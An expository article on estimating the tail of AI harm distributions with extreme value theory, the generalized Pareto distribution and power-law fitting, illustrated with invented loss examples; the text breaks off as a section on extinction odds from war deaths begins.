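# Estimating the tail of AI harm distributions from short and shifting data

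## What the tail of a harm distribution is

Estimating the tail of AI harm means working out how likely an AI system is to cause a harm larger than any on record, and how large that harm could be. Statisticians have long done the same for floods, earthquakes and bank losses, and most of the methods come from that work. On a graph of how often losses of each size occur, the many small losses form a hump on the left, and the few very large ones trail off to the right, forming the tail.

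The tail of a harm distribution can move differently from the rest, because a technology can become safer per use while its worst cases get worse. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI systems that act with little supervision, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) compared an index of incidents with an index of usage from 2023 to 2025. Incidents roughly doubled each year while usage grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by some 80% over the period. The largest losses, however, seem to have grown. The notable case in 2022 was an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. By 2025 it was a lawsuit against Google over AI search results that allegedly cost a Minnesota solar company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Trout and colleagues call their data too noisy and too short for strong conclusions, and a few court cases are thin evidence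 of a trend.

### Severity and the survival function

Severity is the size of the harm from one incident, measured in a unit that can be added up, such as dollars or deaths. Much of the existing data lacks such a unit. The MIT AI Incident Tracker held 1,498 incidents on 10 June 2026, but *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) treats the tracker's severity values as ordinal ratings, which only rank incidents. Two incidents rated 2 do not amount to one rated 4, so a total or average of the ratings has no clear meaning.

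Suppose instead that a company has logged ten losses from its AI agents (the figures are invented): $2,000, $3,000, $4,000, $5,000, $8,000, $10,000, $15,000, $33,000, $120,000 and $1,800,000. The mean is $200,000, but nine of the ten losses are below it, and the largest accounts for 90% of the total. Without that one loss, the mean would be about $22,000, while the median, the halfway point of the list, would fall only from $9,000 to $8,000.

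The survival function, written P(X > x), is the probability that an incident is worse than x. Four of the ten losses exceed $10,000, so the estimate of P(X > $10,000) is 0.4. The estimate is 0.2 for losses above $100,000 and 0.1 for losses above $1 million. It drops to zero above $1.8 million only because that is the largest loss on the list. Nassim Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) uses a levee to illustrate the mistake of treating the largest past event as an upper limit. An engineer who builds only to the height of the worst past flood forgets that this flood exceeded the worst one before it. Estimating the probability of losses beyond the largest so far requires assuming how the survival function continues past that point.

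### Three tails compared

The choice of curve matters a great deal. In the table, every curve has the same median loss, and x is a loss expressed as a multiple of that median.

| Tail | P(X > x) | Worse than 10 times typical | Worse than 100 times | Worse than 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded, largest loss 20 times typical | (1 − x/20)^13.5 | 1 in 12,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Exponential | 2^(−x) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10^30 | 1 in 10^301 |
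| Power law, α = 2 | 0.5·x^(−2) | 1 in 200 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| Power law, α = 1 | 0.5·x^(−1) | 1 in 20 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 2,000 |

Suppose the median loss is $10,000. Under the exponential curve, each additional $10,000 halves the probability that a loss exceeds that size, so a loss above $1 million is too improbable to plan for. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in size divides that probability by the same factor. If α = 1, the factor is ten, and a company with 200 incidents a year should expect a loss above $10 million about once a decade.

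The tail index is the exponent α in the general form P(X > x) ≈ C·x^(−α), where C is a constant. A smaller α means a heavier tail. Other sources use different exponents. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* uses α for the exponent of the density, the curve that a histogram approximates, which is α + 1 in the notation used here. Extreme value theory fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest losses and uses a shape parameter ξ, which equals 1/α for a power law.

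A power-law tail is heavy, while exponential and bounded tails are thin. Some writers use "heavy" more broadly, for any tail that falls off more slowly than an exponential. Newman illustrates the difference with human heights and town populations. The tallest man on record was 4.8 times as tall as the shortest, whereas the largest American city has at least 150,000 times the population of the smallest town. The heights of a few hundred men are therefore enough to estimate roughly how tall men get, but the populations of a few hundred towns give little indication that a city as large as New York exists.

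### When the variance or the mean is infinite

The mean of a loss distribution equals the area under its survival function, and one can add up that area one tenfold range at a time. For the power law with α = 1, the range from 10 to 100 times the typical loss adds about 1.15 typical losses to the mean. Every later tenfold range adds the same amount, so the sum grows without limit. If α is below 1, each range adds more than the one before, so the mean is infinite whenever α ≤ 1. If α is above 1, each range adds less than the one before and the sum settles at a finite value. The variance, the usual measure of spread, is infinite whenever α ≤ 2, by the same reasoning applied to squared losses.

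Every loss in such a model is finite, but the tail index α affects how averages behave as data accumulate. When the variance is finite, four times as much data halves the typical error of an average. When α is between 1 and 2, the average still approaches the true mean, but far more slowly. Taleb's book gives a tail index of 1.13 for the "80/20" pattern, in which a fifth of the cases account for four fifths of the total. At that value, halving the error takes roughly 400 times as much data. According to the book, 92% of observations in an 80/20 power law fall below the true mean, so the average of a small sample will usually be too low. When α ≤ 1, the mean is infinite, and the running average keeps jumping upward as new record losses arrive.

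An infinite mean is a particular problem for insurance, which relies on pooling. Spreading money across independent risks normally makes the total more predictable, but *Distributionally Robust Inference for Extreme Value-at-Risk* (2019) shows that when the mean is infinite, holding a single asset is safer than diversifying. Trout and colleagues warn that losses from AI agents "could become heavy-tailed" if nobody makes much effort to control the largest ones.

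Tails this heavy occur in real loss data. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) collects published estimates of α. These are 0.6 to 0.7 for both cyber losses and nuclear power accidents, and 0.7 to 1.2 across eight lines of banking for operational losses, such as those from fraud and system failure. None of these estimates is for AI, though cyber losses are probably the closest comparison.

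Because the world contains a finite amount of money, one can object that no real loss has an infinite mean. Chen and Wang grant that money is finite but defend infinite-mean models because they fit many data sets better. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) concedes that one can never be sure such a model generated a given data set, and mentions the alternative of cutting the curve off at some level. A cut-off makes the expected loss finite, but the result depends heavily on where the cut-off is, and ordinary losses give no information about where to set it. With α = 0.65, the typical loss still at $10,000, and every loss above a cap counted as equal to the cap, a cap of $10 million gives an expected loss of about $154,000. The expected loss rises to about $1.8 million with a cap of $10 billion and about $20 million with a cap of $10 trillion.

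### Three meanings of "bounded"

When people call a kind of harm bounded, they may mean that there is a largest possible loss, that the expected loss is finite, or that the victim could recover from even the largest loss. People can switch between these meanings when arguing about AI risk, so it helps to distinguish them.

A distribution has a finite right endpoint if losses cannot exceed some value. The word "bounded", used alone, is best reserved for such distributions. Taleb and Cirillo (2015) point out in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* that an endpoint guarantees a finite mean and a finite variance. But if the endpoint lies far above the largest loss yet seen, the bounded distribution is practically indistinguishable from an unbounded power law over the range of the observations, which raises the question of whether anyone could ever prove a bound from data.

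A finite expected loss is a weaker property than an endpoint. The exponential curve and a power law with α = 2 both have finite means but no endpoint. If the mean is finite, an insurer can set a premium that covers losses in the long run, though a large loss could still bankrupt it before then.

Whether a loss is recoverable depends on who bears it. A large bank would recover from the $1.8 million loss in the invented list, but the same loss would put a small firm out of business. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, calls a harm "endurable" if the people affected can recover or find ways to cope, and "terminal" if it kills them or cripples them irreversibly. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, similarly distinguish harm from ruin. They also use "bounded" to mean recoverable, so in their usage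 a gambler's loss is bounded as long as the gambler can earn a new stake.

The meanings of "tail" are easy to confuse, as a comment on the online essay *What's hard about long tails* shows. The essay imagines a fire insurer with $2.5 million in monthly revenue and claims that follow a power law with an infinite mean. Every claim is finite, but the expected profit is minus infinity. A commenter objected that the insurer's payout must have a ceiling, say $10 billion once in a million months, and calculated that the company would then be profitable on average. Such a ceiling does make the expected loss finite, but $10 billion is more than three centuries of the company's revenue, so a payout of that size would still bankrupt it.

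Every harm on Earth is bounded in the strict sense. Taleb and Cirillo observe that a war cannot kill more people than are alive, that environmental damage cannot extend beyond the planet, and that a company's sales cannot exceed GDP. Population and wealth limit AI harms too, so calling one bounded is not very informative. It is more useful to ask whether the bound lies below ruin, and for whom. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes below $50 billion and almost none above that, although a country could recover from a loss that would overwhelm an insurance market. The answer also depends on the harm pathway, the route from an AI system to a harm. A chatbot with authority to refund airfares can lose at most what the airline allows it to pay out, while an AI system that helps someone design a pathogen has no comparable limit below the size of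 the population.

### Why the answer matters for trial and error

Societies have mostly made technology safe by using it, suffering accidents and fixing the causes. In *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky argued that learning from error and recovering is usually better than trying to prevent every harm in advance, though he accepted that some large-scale harms call for prevention. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) describes adaptation to AI as a repeating cycle in which people identify risks, choose responses, put them in place and measure the results. The cycle can repeat only if society survives each round. Bostrom rules out trial and error for existential risks because nobody would be left to learn from the error.

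The same condition arises in the theory of machine learning. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) write in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that nearly all of this theory assumes a learner can recover from any mistake. A self-driving car, however, cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. In their example, a learner faces two untried actions, one leading to permanent high reward and the other to permanent low reward, and it cannot tell which is which without trying one. Their solution is to have the learner ask a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations. Under certain assumptions, including that lessons carry over between similar situations, they prove that the learner's average performance approaches the mentor's while its requests for help become ever rarer.

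Small risks of ruin also add up. At a constant 1 in 10,000 per exposure, the chance of ruin reaches 63% after 10,000 exposures and 99% after 50,000. This result depends on the risk staying constant. If people could halve the risk after every exposure, the total would never exceed 2 in 10,000, so Taleb and colleagues go too far when they infer that one should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable. But it is hard to know what to fix. The fire insurer in *What's hard about long tails* removes the cause of each large fire after it happens and eventually prevents 95% of fires, but the rare enormous ones have other causes and remain as likely as before.

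How far the tail extends therefore matters a great deal for each harm pathway, but the record of AI incidents is a poor guide to it. The record is short, since *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) dates the spread of general-purpose AI to billions of users only from the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. Incidents are also underreported because the databases rely on media coverage, a limitation that *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) acknowledges for its own sample of 1,901 incidents. Finally, the systems keep changing. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task coding agents can complete unaided doubles about every four months, so even last year's losses came from much less capable technology.

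## Extreme value theory: estimating losses larger than any observed

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with very large values, including values larger than any observed so far. *An Introduction to Statistical Modeling of Extreme Values* (Coles, 2001) gives the example of a sea wall that has to last 100 years when local sea-level records cover only ten. The theory narrows the choice of curve for levels beyond the record because, under fairly general conditions, the far tails of very different distributions come to resemble one family of curves.

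By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent measurements follows a bell-shaped normal distribution almost regardless of how the individual measurements vary. Extreme value theory has two similar theorems, one for the largest of many observations and one for all observations above a high threshold. Analysts of losses mostly use the threshold theorem, but it is easiest to understand after the theorem for the largest value.

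### The largest of many losses

Suppose that n losses are independent draws from one distribution, and write F(x) for the probability that a loss is at most x. The largest loss is at most x only if every loss is, which has probability F(x)^n. This formula would be enough if F were known exactly, but F has to be estimated, and raising it to the power n magnifies small errors. If an estimate of F implies that 1 loss in 1,000 exceeds x, the probability that the largest of 1,000 losses is at most x comes out at 37%. If the true share is 2 in 1,000, the probability is only 14%.

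In 1928 Fisher and Tippett looked instead for the shape that F(x)^n approaches as n grows, and in 1943 Gnedenko supplied a rigorous proof. The largest loss tends to rise as n grows, so they subtracted a number b_n from it and divided the result by a number a_n to keep it on a steady scale. According to the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, if some choice of these numbers makes the distribution of the rescaled maximum settle on a limit that is not just a single point, the limit must have the form

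H(z) = exp(−[1 + ξ(z − μ)/ψ]^(−1/ξ)).

This is the generalized extreme value distribution (GEV). μ sets its location, ψ its scale and ξ its shape, and the formula applies where the expression in square brackets is positive. When ξ is 0, the formula becomes exp(−exp(−(z − μ)/ψ)).

Coles sketches why the limit must be a GEV distribution. If a very large number of losses is divided into k batches of equal size, the largest loss overall is also the largest of the k batch maxima. If the batches are large, the batch maxima and the overall maximum must both follow the limiting shape. H^k must therefore be the same curve as the limit H, apart from a shift and a change of scale, and only GEV distributions have that property.

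### Losses above a threshold

To fit a generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution, an analyst divides the record into blocks, usually years, and keeps the largest value in each. This would waste most of the data on AI incidents. Four years of records would give only four maxima, and the analyst would discard the second-largest loss of a bad year even if it exceeded the largest loss of every other year.

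The threshold method keeps every loss above some high value u. Each such loss is an exceedance, and the amount y by which it exceeds u is its excess. The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, which dates from 1974 and 1975, gives the approximate distribution of the excesses. For a high enough threshold, the probability that an excess is at most y is close to

G(y) = 1 − (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

This curve is the generalized Pareto distribution (GPD). The scale σ sets the general size of the excesses and has the same units as the losses. When ξ is 0, the curve becomes the exponential 1 − e^(−y/σ).

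The GPD follows from the GEV. If F(x)^n is close to a GEV, taking logarithms shows that for large x, the expected number of losses above x, n(1 − F(x)), is close to [1 + ξ(x − μ)/ψ]^(−1/ξ). Dividing this expression at x = u + y by its value at x = u gives the probability that a loss already above u also exceeds u + y. The factor n cancels, leaving (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ), with σ = ψ + ξ(u − μ). The shape parameter ξ is therefore the same in both distributions. Pickands proved that the excesses approach a GPD if and only if the rescaled maxima approach a GEV, as Smith and Weissman explain in *Extreme Values*, a draft textbook.

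The sign of ξ determines what kind of tail the curve has:

- If ξ is negative, the GPD has a right endpoint at u − σ/ξ. Suppose losses are equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and $1 million. Their excesses over $900,000 are then equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and $100,000, which is a GPD with ξ = −1 and σ = $100,000. The formula puts the endpoint at $1 million, as it should.
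- If ξ is 0, the tail is exponential. The excesses have the same distribution whatever the threshold, so a loss that has passed $10 million is no more likely to grow by another million than one that has just passed $1 million.
- If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with α = 1/ξ, and the excesses grow in proportion to the threshold. When ξ is 1, about half of the losses above $1 million also exceed $2 million, and about half of those above $1 billion exceed $2 billion. In terms of ξ, the variance is infinite from 1/2 upward and the mean from 1 upward.

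A limiting ξ of 0 does not prove that losses are unbounded, because some distributions with a finite right endpoint also have this limit, as Smith and Weissman note. These distributions' tails thin out so quickly near the endpoint that the excesses look exponential.

### The conditions

Both theorems assume independent draws from a single distribution in a "domain of attraction", meaning that its rescaled maxima have a GEV limit. For a positive ξ, each tenfold increase in size far out in the tail must divide the probability of exceeding that size by nearly the same factor, as under a power law.

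Most distributions in common use meet this requirement, though *Functional Peaks-over-threshold Analysis* (2020) describes the conditions as "broadly but not universally satisfied". One exception is the tail P(X > x) = 1/ln x. With this tail, squaring the size of a loss only halves the probability of exceeding it, and no rescaling brings the maxima to a limit. A finite data set cannot rule out such a tail. Resnick writes in *Extreme Values, Regular Variation and Point Processes*, a standard mathematical treatment, that in applications "we robustly hope" that the distribution is in a domain of attraction.

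Independence is often easier to examine. Smith and Weissman describe 15 years of insurance claims by a multinational oil company, in which several of the 425 claims seemed to come from the same event. Grouping those claims left 393. The largest made up 26% of the total cost, and the ten largest made up 55%. An analyst of AI losses would have to group claims in the same way if one faulty model update harmed hundreds of firms on the same day. However, Coles shows that maxima still follow a GEV when neighboring observations influence each other, provided that extreme events far apart in time are nearly independent and the process is stationary, meaning that its distribution does not change over time.

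Stationarity is the hardest condition to defend for AI. Coles makes a related point about sea levels. Engineers speak of a "1,000-year" level, but the climate will not stay the same for 1,000 years, so he prefers to speak of a level with a small probability of occurring in any one year under current conditions. Analysts can let σ and ξ vary with time, but they must then estimate more parameters from the same data.

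### Choosing the threshold

To use the GPD, an analyst must first choose the threshold above which a loss counts as extreme. If the threshold is too low, the sample includes ordinary losses that do not follow the GPD, which biases the estimates in a way that more data will not fix. If it is too high, few losses remain and the estimates have high variance, meaning they depend heavily on chance. According to Coles, analysts usually take the lowest threshold at which the GPD fits reasonably well.

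One aid is the mean-excess plot, which shows the average excess for each possible threshold. If the excesses over some threshold u₀ follow a GPD with ξ below 1, the average excess over any higher threshold u is

e(u) = [σ + ξ(u − u₀)]/(1 − ξ).

This average excess is a straight line in u, with slope ξ/(1 − ξ), so the analyst looks for the point beyond which the plot is roughly straight. The line rises if the tail is heavy and falls if it is bounded. Suppose σ is $2 million at a threshold of $1 million. If ξ is 0.8, raising the threshold to $2 million raises the average excess from $10 million to $14 million. If ξ is −0.1, the average excess falls from $1.8 million to $1.7 million.

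The plot can be hard to read. Coles applies it to 48 years of daily rainfall, where it is curved below about 30 mm, roughly straight from there to 60 mm, and then drops sharply. Only six days were wetter than 60 mm, too few to show that the true tail begins there, so Coles sets the threshold at 30 mm, which leaves 152 exceedances among 17,531 days. The plot is not usable when ξ is 1 or more, because the average excess is then infinite. The estimates for cyber losses that Chen and Wang collected correspond to a ξ of about 1.4 to 1.7. If AI losses have a similar tail, the sample averages on the plot will not converge to finite values as more data are added.

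A stability plot avoids this problem. The analyst fits the GPD at many thresholds u and plots the estimates of ξ, which should stay level once the threshold is high enough. The scale σ changes with the threshold even when the model is right, so instead of σ the analyst plots σ − ξu, which should also stay level.

The choice of threshold can greatly change an estimated maximum. In *Distribution of Maximum Earthquake Magnitudes in Future Time Intervals*, Pisarenko, Sornette and Rodkin (2009) analysed a Japanese earthquake catalogue covering 1923 to 2007. They assumed that magnitudes have an upper limit and fitted a GPD with negative ξ at several thresholds. Raising the threshold from magnitude 6.05 to 6.35 changed ξ from −0.05 to −0.23 and lowered the estimated maximum from magnitude 17.87 to 9.11. Each whole step of magnitude represents about 32 times as much energy, so the two maxima differ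 in energy by a factor of more than ten trillion. The fit at 6.05 was the worst of the five they report, and they prefer a threshold of 6.25, where the fit was best. They also estimated the magnitude that the largest earthquake in ten years has a 90% chance of staying below. This estimate changed much less, from 8.73 at the lower threshold to 8.24 at the higher one, so they recommend estimates of this kind over estimates of an absolute maximum.

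### Fitting the curve

With the threshold fixed, the analyst estimates σ and ξ, most often by maximum likelihood. This method picks the values under which the observed excesses would have been most probable. For k excesses y₁, …, y_k, a computer searches for the σ and ξ that maximize

−k ln σ − (1 + 1/ξ) Σ ln(1 + ξy_i/σ).

The maximum likelihood estimates have no algebraic solution, but a numerical search finds them quickly. Several other estimators work only for power-law tails, whereas maximum likelihood for the GPD estimates the sign of ξ from the data. For the rainfall record, Coles obtains σ = 7.44 mm and ξ = 0.184, a moderately heavy tail.

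The analyst should then compare the fitted curve with the data, for instance by plotting the observed excesses against those the curve predicts. A bad match is a reason to reject the model, but a good match shows only that the model fits losses within the record. Coles calls a good match a reasonable prerequisite for extrapolating, not a justification.

### From the curve to a loss size

The GPD describes only losses above the threshold, so the analyst also needs ζ, the share of all incidents that exceed u. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the survival function above the threshold:

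P(X > x) = ζ·[1 + ξ(x − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ).

Setting this equal to a small probability p and solving for x gives the loss that a share p of incidents exceed:

x_p = u + (σ/ξ)·[(ζ/p)^ξ − 1].

If ξ is 0, the formula becomes u + σ·ln(ζ/p). Engineers call x_p a return level because an event at least that large returns on average once every 1/p observations. A company with 200 incidents a year would expect to exceed its 1-in-1,000 loss about once every five years. For the rainfall record, the formula gives a 100-year return level of 106 mm in a day, with a 95% confidence interval from 82 to 186 mm.

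Suppose an insurer has logged 2,000 losses from AI systems, of which 100 exceed $1 million. Then u is $1 million and ζ is 5%. Suppose also that σ is $2 million. The table gives the resulting losses for three values of ξ.

| Share of incidents that are worse | ξ = −0.1 | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $4.0 million | $4.2 million | $7.6 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $7.5 million | $8.8 million | $56 million |
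| 1 in 10,000 | $10 million | $13 million | $360 million |
| 1 in 1 million | $14 million | $23 million | $14 billion |
| Right endpoint | $21 million | none | none |

The highest figure is less than twice the lowest at the 1-in-100 level, which about 20 of the insurer's losses should exceed, but about a thousand times the lowest at the 1-in-a-million level. Even a modest error in ξ matters at that level. If ξ were 0.7 instead of 0.8, the 1-in-a-million loss would be $5.6 billion instead of $14 billion, and a short record usually leaves ξ uncertain by more than 0.1.

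With ξ = −0.1, the endpoint is $1 million + $2 million/0.1 = $21 million. The insurer can treat this as the most it could lose on one incident only if σ and ξ are both right. An example from Smith and Weissman shows the danger of relying on an estimated endpoint. In June 2021 the Canadian city of Kelowna reached 44.6°C, more than 5°C above the second-highest yearly maximum in its record from 1984 to 2022. Smith and Weissman fitted a GEV to the yearly maxima up to 2020, allowing for the average temperature in the region. The fitted model gave a 44% probability that the right endpoint was no higher than the 44.6°C reached the following year.

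### How far out the limit begins to hold

Both theorems are about limits. They justify using a GPD for excesses over a sufficiently high threshold but do not give that threshold, which depends on the unknown underlying distribution.

Even for the normal distribution, the sample maximum converges slowly to its limiting form, which has ξ = 0. Smith and Weissman show that the error in the approximation shrinks in proportion to 1/ln n, so going from a thousand observations to a million only halves it. A GEV whose ξ changes with n gives a much better approximation, and their formulas imply a ξ of about −0.10 for the largest of 1,000 observations and −0.04 for the largest of a million. Because a negative ξ implies a finite endpoint, an analyst with such data could easily estimate an endpoint for a distribution that has none.

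For loss data, the more worrying errors involve tails that look heavy. Suppose an insurer's losses are lognormal, with a median of about $37,000 and a standard deviation of 2 in their natural logarithms, so that 5% of losses exceed $1 million. The limiting ξ is also 0 here, yet a GPD that matches the median and upper quartile of the losses above $1 million has a ξ of about 0.69. Its estimate of the 1-in-1,000 loss is $21 million, fairly close to the true $18 million, but its estimate of the 1-in-a-million loss is $2.6 billion, about five times the true $500 million. With 2,000 losses on record, the insurer could roughly check the first estimate, but it would need a record hundreds of times longer to discover the error in the second. Raising the threshold would reduce the error only slowly and would leave fewer losses to fit.

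A cut-off in the tail creates a different problem. Suppose dollar losses follow a power law that ends abruptly at $10 trillion because the world's wealth is finite. The limiting ξ is then −1, however heavy the tail is below that point, but the excesses approach this limit only at thresholds close to $10 trillion. At a threshold of $1 million, a positive ξ describes them far better. In *Estimating the maximum possible earthquake magnitude using extreme value methodology*, Beirlant, Kijko and colleagues (2017) studied earthquakes caused by gas extraction in the Dutch province of Groningen, where the cut-off was closer to the data. They used a truncated version of the GPD, which is more suitable when the data come close enough to the cut-off for it to change the shape of the observed tail.

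Coles admits that extrapolating despite these difficulties takes a leap of faith and that he has no simple defense of it. But he argues that people have to build sea walls anyway, and that a method with some mathematical rationale is better than one with none. Embrechts, Klüppelberg and Mikosch take much the same position in *Modelling Extremal Events for Insurance and Finance*. They quote the statistician Jonathan Tawn, who said that extreme value theory "cannot do magic" but is much better than guesswork or fitting a convenient curve. This is a good argument for choosing the GPD over an arbitrary curve, but it does not make a 1-in-a-million estimate from 2,000 losses reliable. Coles advises treating the usual margin of error on a return level as a minimum, because it leaves out the possibility that the model is wrong.

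## Power-law fitting and the choice between rival curves

Many analysts assume a power law from the start instead of fitting a GPD, and estimate only its exponent, often because a graph of the data looks straight. A recent example is *RiskNet* (2026), a data set of AI incidents in the news, which groups 264,776 news reports into 54,386 incidents. A plot of how many incidents drew more than a given number of reports was roughly straight in the tail, with a fitted exponent of about 2.53. But this exponent describes press attention, and an incident with a thousand reports need not have done more harm than one with ten. The ratings in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* do measure the severity of harm, but they have only five positive levels, so there is no tail to fit. Most of what is known about these methods therefore comes from data on wars, markets and natural disasters.

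### Straight lines on logarithmic axes

Taking logarithms of P(X > x) = C·x^(−α) gives ln P = ln C − α·ln x. On logarithmic axes, P(X > x) is therefore a straight line with slope −α, and the density is a straight line with slope −(α + 1). The traditional method is to plot a histogram on these axes, fit a straight line by least squares and calculate the exponent from its slope.

Goldstein, Morris and Yen, in *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution*, tested several ways of estimating the exponent on artificial data. They drew 10,000 whole numbers from a power law with a density exponent of 2.5 and repeated the experiment 50 times. A line through the full histogram gave an average estimate of 1.59, or 36% too low. Grouping the values into bins of increasing width gave 1.78, or 29% too low. Maximum likelihood averaged 2.50. A line through only the first five points did too, but its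 estimates varied more than twice as much.

The bias comes from the far end of the histogram. Most large values never occur in the sample, and most of the rest occur only once. Zero has no logarithm, so the values that never occur drop out of the fit. Those that occur once all stay in at the same height, and this flat row of points makes the fitted line less steep. The fit therefore greatly overstates the risk of extreme values. The true density exponent of 2.5 means a tail index of 1.5 and a finite mean, while the fitted exponent of 1.59 means a tail index of 0.59 and an infinite mean. With the true exponent, about 1 in 32,000 of the values above a high threshold are more than 1,000 times that threshold, compared with about 1 in 59 with the fitted one.

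Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data*, ran a similar test and found that fitting a line to the survival function works much better, but the margins of error were still wrong. One such fit estimated the exponent as 2.570 with a standard error of 0.006, when the true value was 2.5, more than ten standard errors away. The usual error formula treats the points on a survival plot as independent, but each point counts all the larger values, so neighboring points share most of their data.

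A straight line on a log-log plot is also weak evidence of a power law. Clauset and colleagues plotted samples of 100 values from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential distribution, and all three looked roughly straight.

### The Clauset–Shalizi–Newman procedure

Clauset and colleagues replace the straight line with a procedure in four steps. The first is to estimate the exponent by maximum likelihood, taking as given a lower limit x_min above which the power law holds. For n losses above x_min, the estimate is

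α̂ = n / Σ ln(x_i/x_min).

Their formula has an extra 1 because they use the exponent of the density. In the invented list of ten losses from earlier, four exceed $10,000: $15,000, $33,000, $120,000 and $1.8 million. The logarithms of their ratios to $10,000 add up to 9.28, so α̂ is 4/9.28, or 0.43. Four losses are far too few for a reliable estimate, and Clauset and colleagues suggest at least 50.

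The Hill estimator, a standard tool in finance and insurance, is the same formula with one of the losses as the threshold. The analyst picks a number k, sets x_min to the (k + 1)th largest loss and averages the logarithms of the ratios for the k losses above it. This average estimates ξ, and its reciprocal estimates α. The calculation above is a Hill estimate with k = 4. The Hill estimate also maximizes the GPD likelihood if σ is fixed at ξu, the value at which the GPD becomes a pure power law. Because every ratio is above 1, the Hill estimate of ξ is positive even when the losses come from a bounded distribution.

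The second step is to choose x_min. For each candidate value, the analyst fits α and measures the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest vertical gap between the cumulative distribution of the data above x_min and that of the fitted curve:

D = max |S(x) − F(x)|.

As with the GPD threshold, x_min can be too low or too high. Either mistake increases D, so the analyst chooses the x_min with the smallest D. In a deliberately difficult test, the method needed about 1,000 observations above x_min to work well. It also has a drawback for studying catastrophes. D is insensitive to the largest losses, where both cumulative curves are close to 1, so the choice of x_min depends mostly on the many losses just above it.

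Next, the analyst tests whether the power law is plausible with a bootstrap, which compares the real data with many artificial data sets. Each artificial set has as many losses as the real one, drawn from the fitted power law above x_min and from the actual losses below it. The analyst fits a new power law to each set and measures its D. The p-value is the share of artificial sets that fit worse than the real data, and Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if it is 0.1 or less. The refitting matters because a curve fits the data used to choose it better than it fits other data. Standard Kolmogorov–Smirnov tables don't account for this, so a test that uses them rejects the power law too rarely. Goldstein and colleagues published a corrected table.

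A high p-value can simply mean that there are too few data. With 100 observations or fewer, samples from the lognormal and the exponential usually passed the test too. The last step is therefore to compare the power law with rival curves:

- In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the loss follows a normal distribution.
- In a stretched exponential, P(X > x) = exp(−(x/x₀)^β) with β below 1. It falls more slowly than an exponential but eventually faster than any power law.
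- A power law with a cutoff has a density proportional to x^(−(α+1))·e^(−λx). It behaves like a power law for losses well below 1/λ and like an exponential for much larger ones.

For each loss, the analyst takes the logarithm of its density under the power law and subtracts the logarithm of its density under the rival. The sum of these differences is the log-likelihood ratio, and a positive sum favors the power law. The spread of the differences indicates how large a sum could arise by chance, and the test is inconclusive if the sum is within that range. Comparing the power law with a version that has a cutoff needs a modified test, because adding a cutoff can never make the fit worse.

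### What 24 data sets showed

Clauset and colleagues applied the procedure to 24 data sets that other researchers had described as power laws, from word counts in *Moby Dick* to deaths in wars. Seventeen passed the goodness-of-fit test. The seven that failed included earthquakes, forest fires and the wealth of the richest Americans.

The power law did less well against the lognormal. With their limit of 0.1, the comparison was inconclusive for 18 of the 24 data sets. The lognormal fitted better for five, and the power law for only one, the sizes of files sent over the web, which had failed the goodness-of-fit test. So the power law did not clearly beat the lognormal for any of the 17 data sets that passed that test. Adding a cutoff to the power law clearly improved the fit for nine of the 24.

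Wars and terrorist attacks are the closest of these to AI harms, and the results for both were inconclusive. The war data had 70 wars above x_min and a tail index of 0.7. The terrorism data had 547 attacks and a tail index of 1.4. Both datasets were also compatible with a stretched exponential.

In such cases, Clauset and colleagues suggest using theory to work out which curve the underlying process should produce. Inferring a particular process from a good fit is unsafe. Touboul and Destexhe (2015), in *Power-law statistics and universal scaling in the absence of criticality*, simulated a network of nerve cells whose bursts of activity passed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for a power law with a p-value above 0.99. Some neuroscientists had taken such power laws as a sign that the brain operates near a phase transition, but the simulated network was far from one.

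### Two curves through the same 200 losses

When two curves fit the data equally well, how far the analyst extrapolates determines whether the choice between them matters. In an invented example, a company has recorded 200 losses above $10,000. One analyst fits a power law with α = 1, and another fits the upper part of a lognormal with a median of $200 and a standard deviation of 2.4 in the natural logarithm.

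| | Recorded | Power law | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses above $20,000 | 102 | 100 | 107 |
| Losses above $50,000 | 41 | 40 | 42 |
| Losses above $100,000 | 19 | 20 | 19 |
| Losses above $1 million | 1 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Size that 1 loss in a million exceeds | – | $10 billion | $70 million |

The recorded counts are only about 1.1 times as probable under the lognormal as under the power law, which is too small a difference to justify choosing either. But the loss with a 1-in-a-million chance of being exceeded is about 140 times as large under the power law. That loss is $10 billion under the power law, while the lognormal gives a loss above $10 billion a chance of about 1 in 700 billion. The company would need data on well over a thousand losses before a likelihood-ratio test could reliably tell the two curves apart.

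### Extinction odds from war deaths

A dispute on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, concerned a much larger extrapolation. Stephen Clare had put the chance of an extinction-level war this century at about 1%, or about 0.0124% a year, based on a power law that the political scientist Bear Braumoeller fitted to deaths per war. Vasco, in *Can a war cause human extinction?*, suspected that using a power law had made the estimate far too high.

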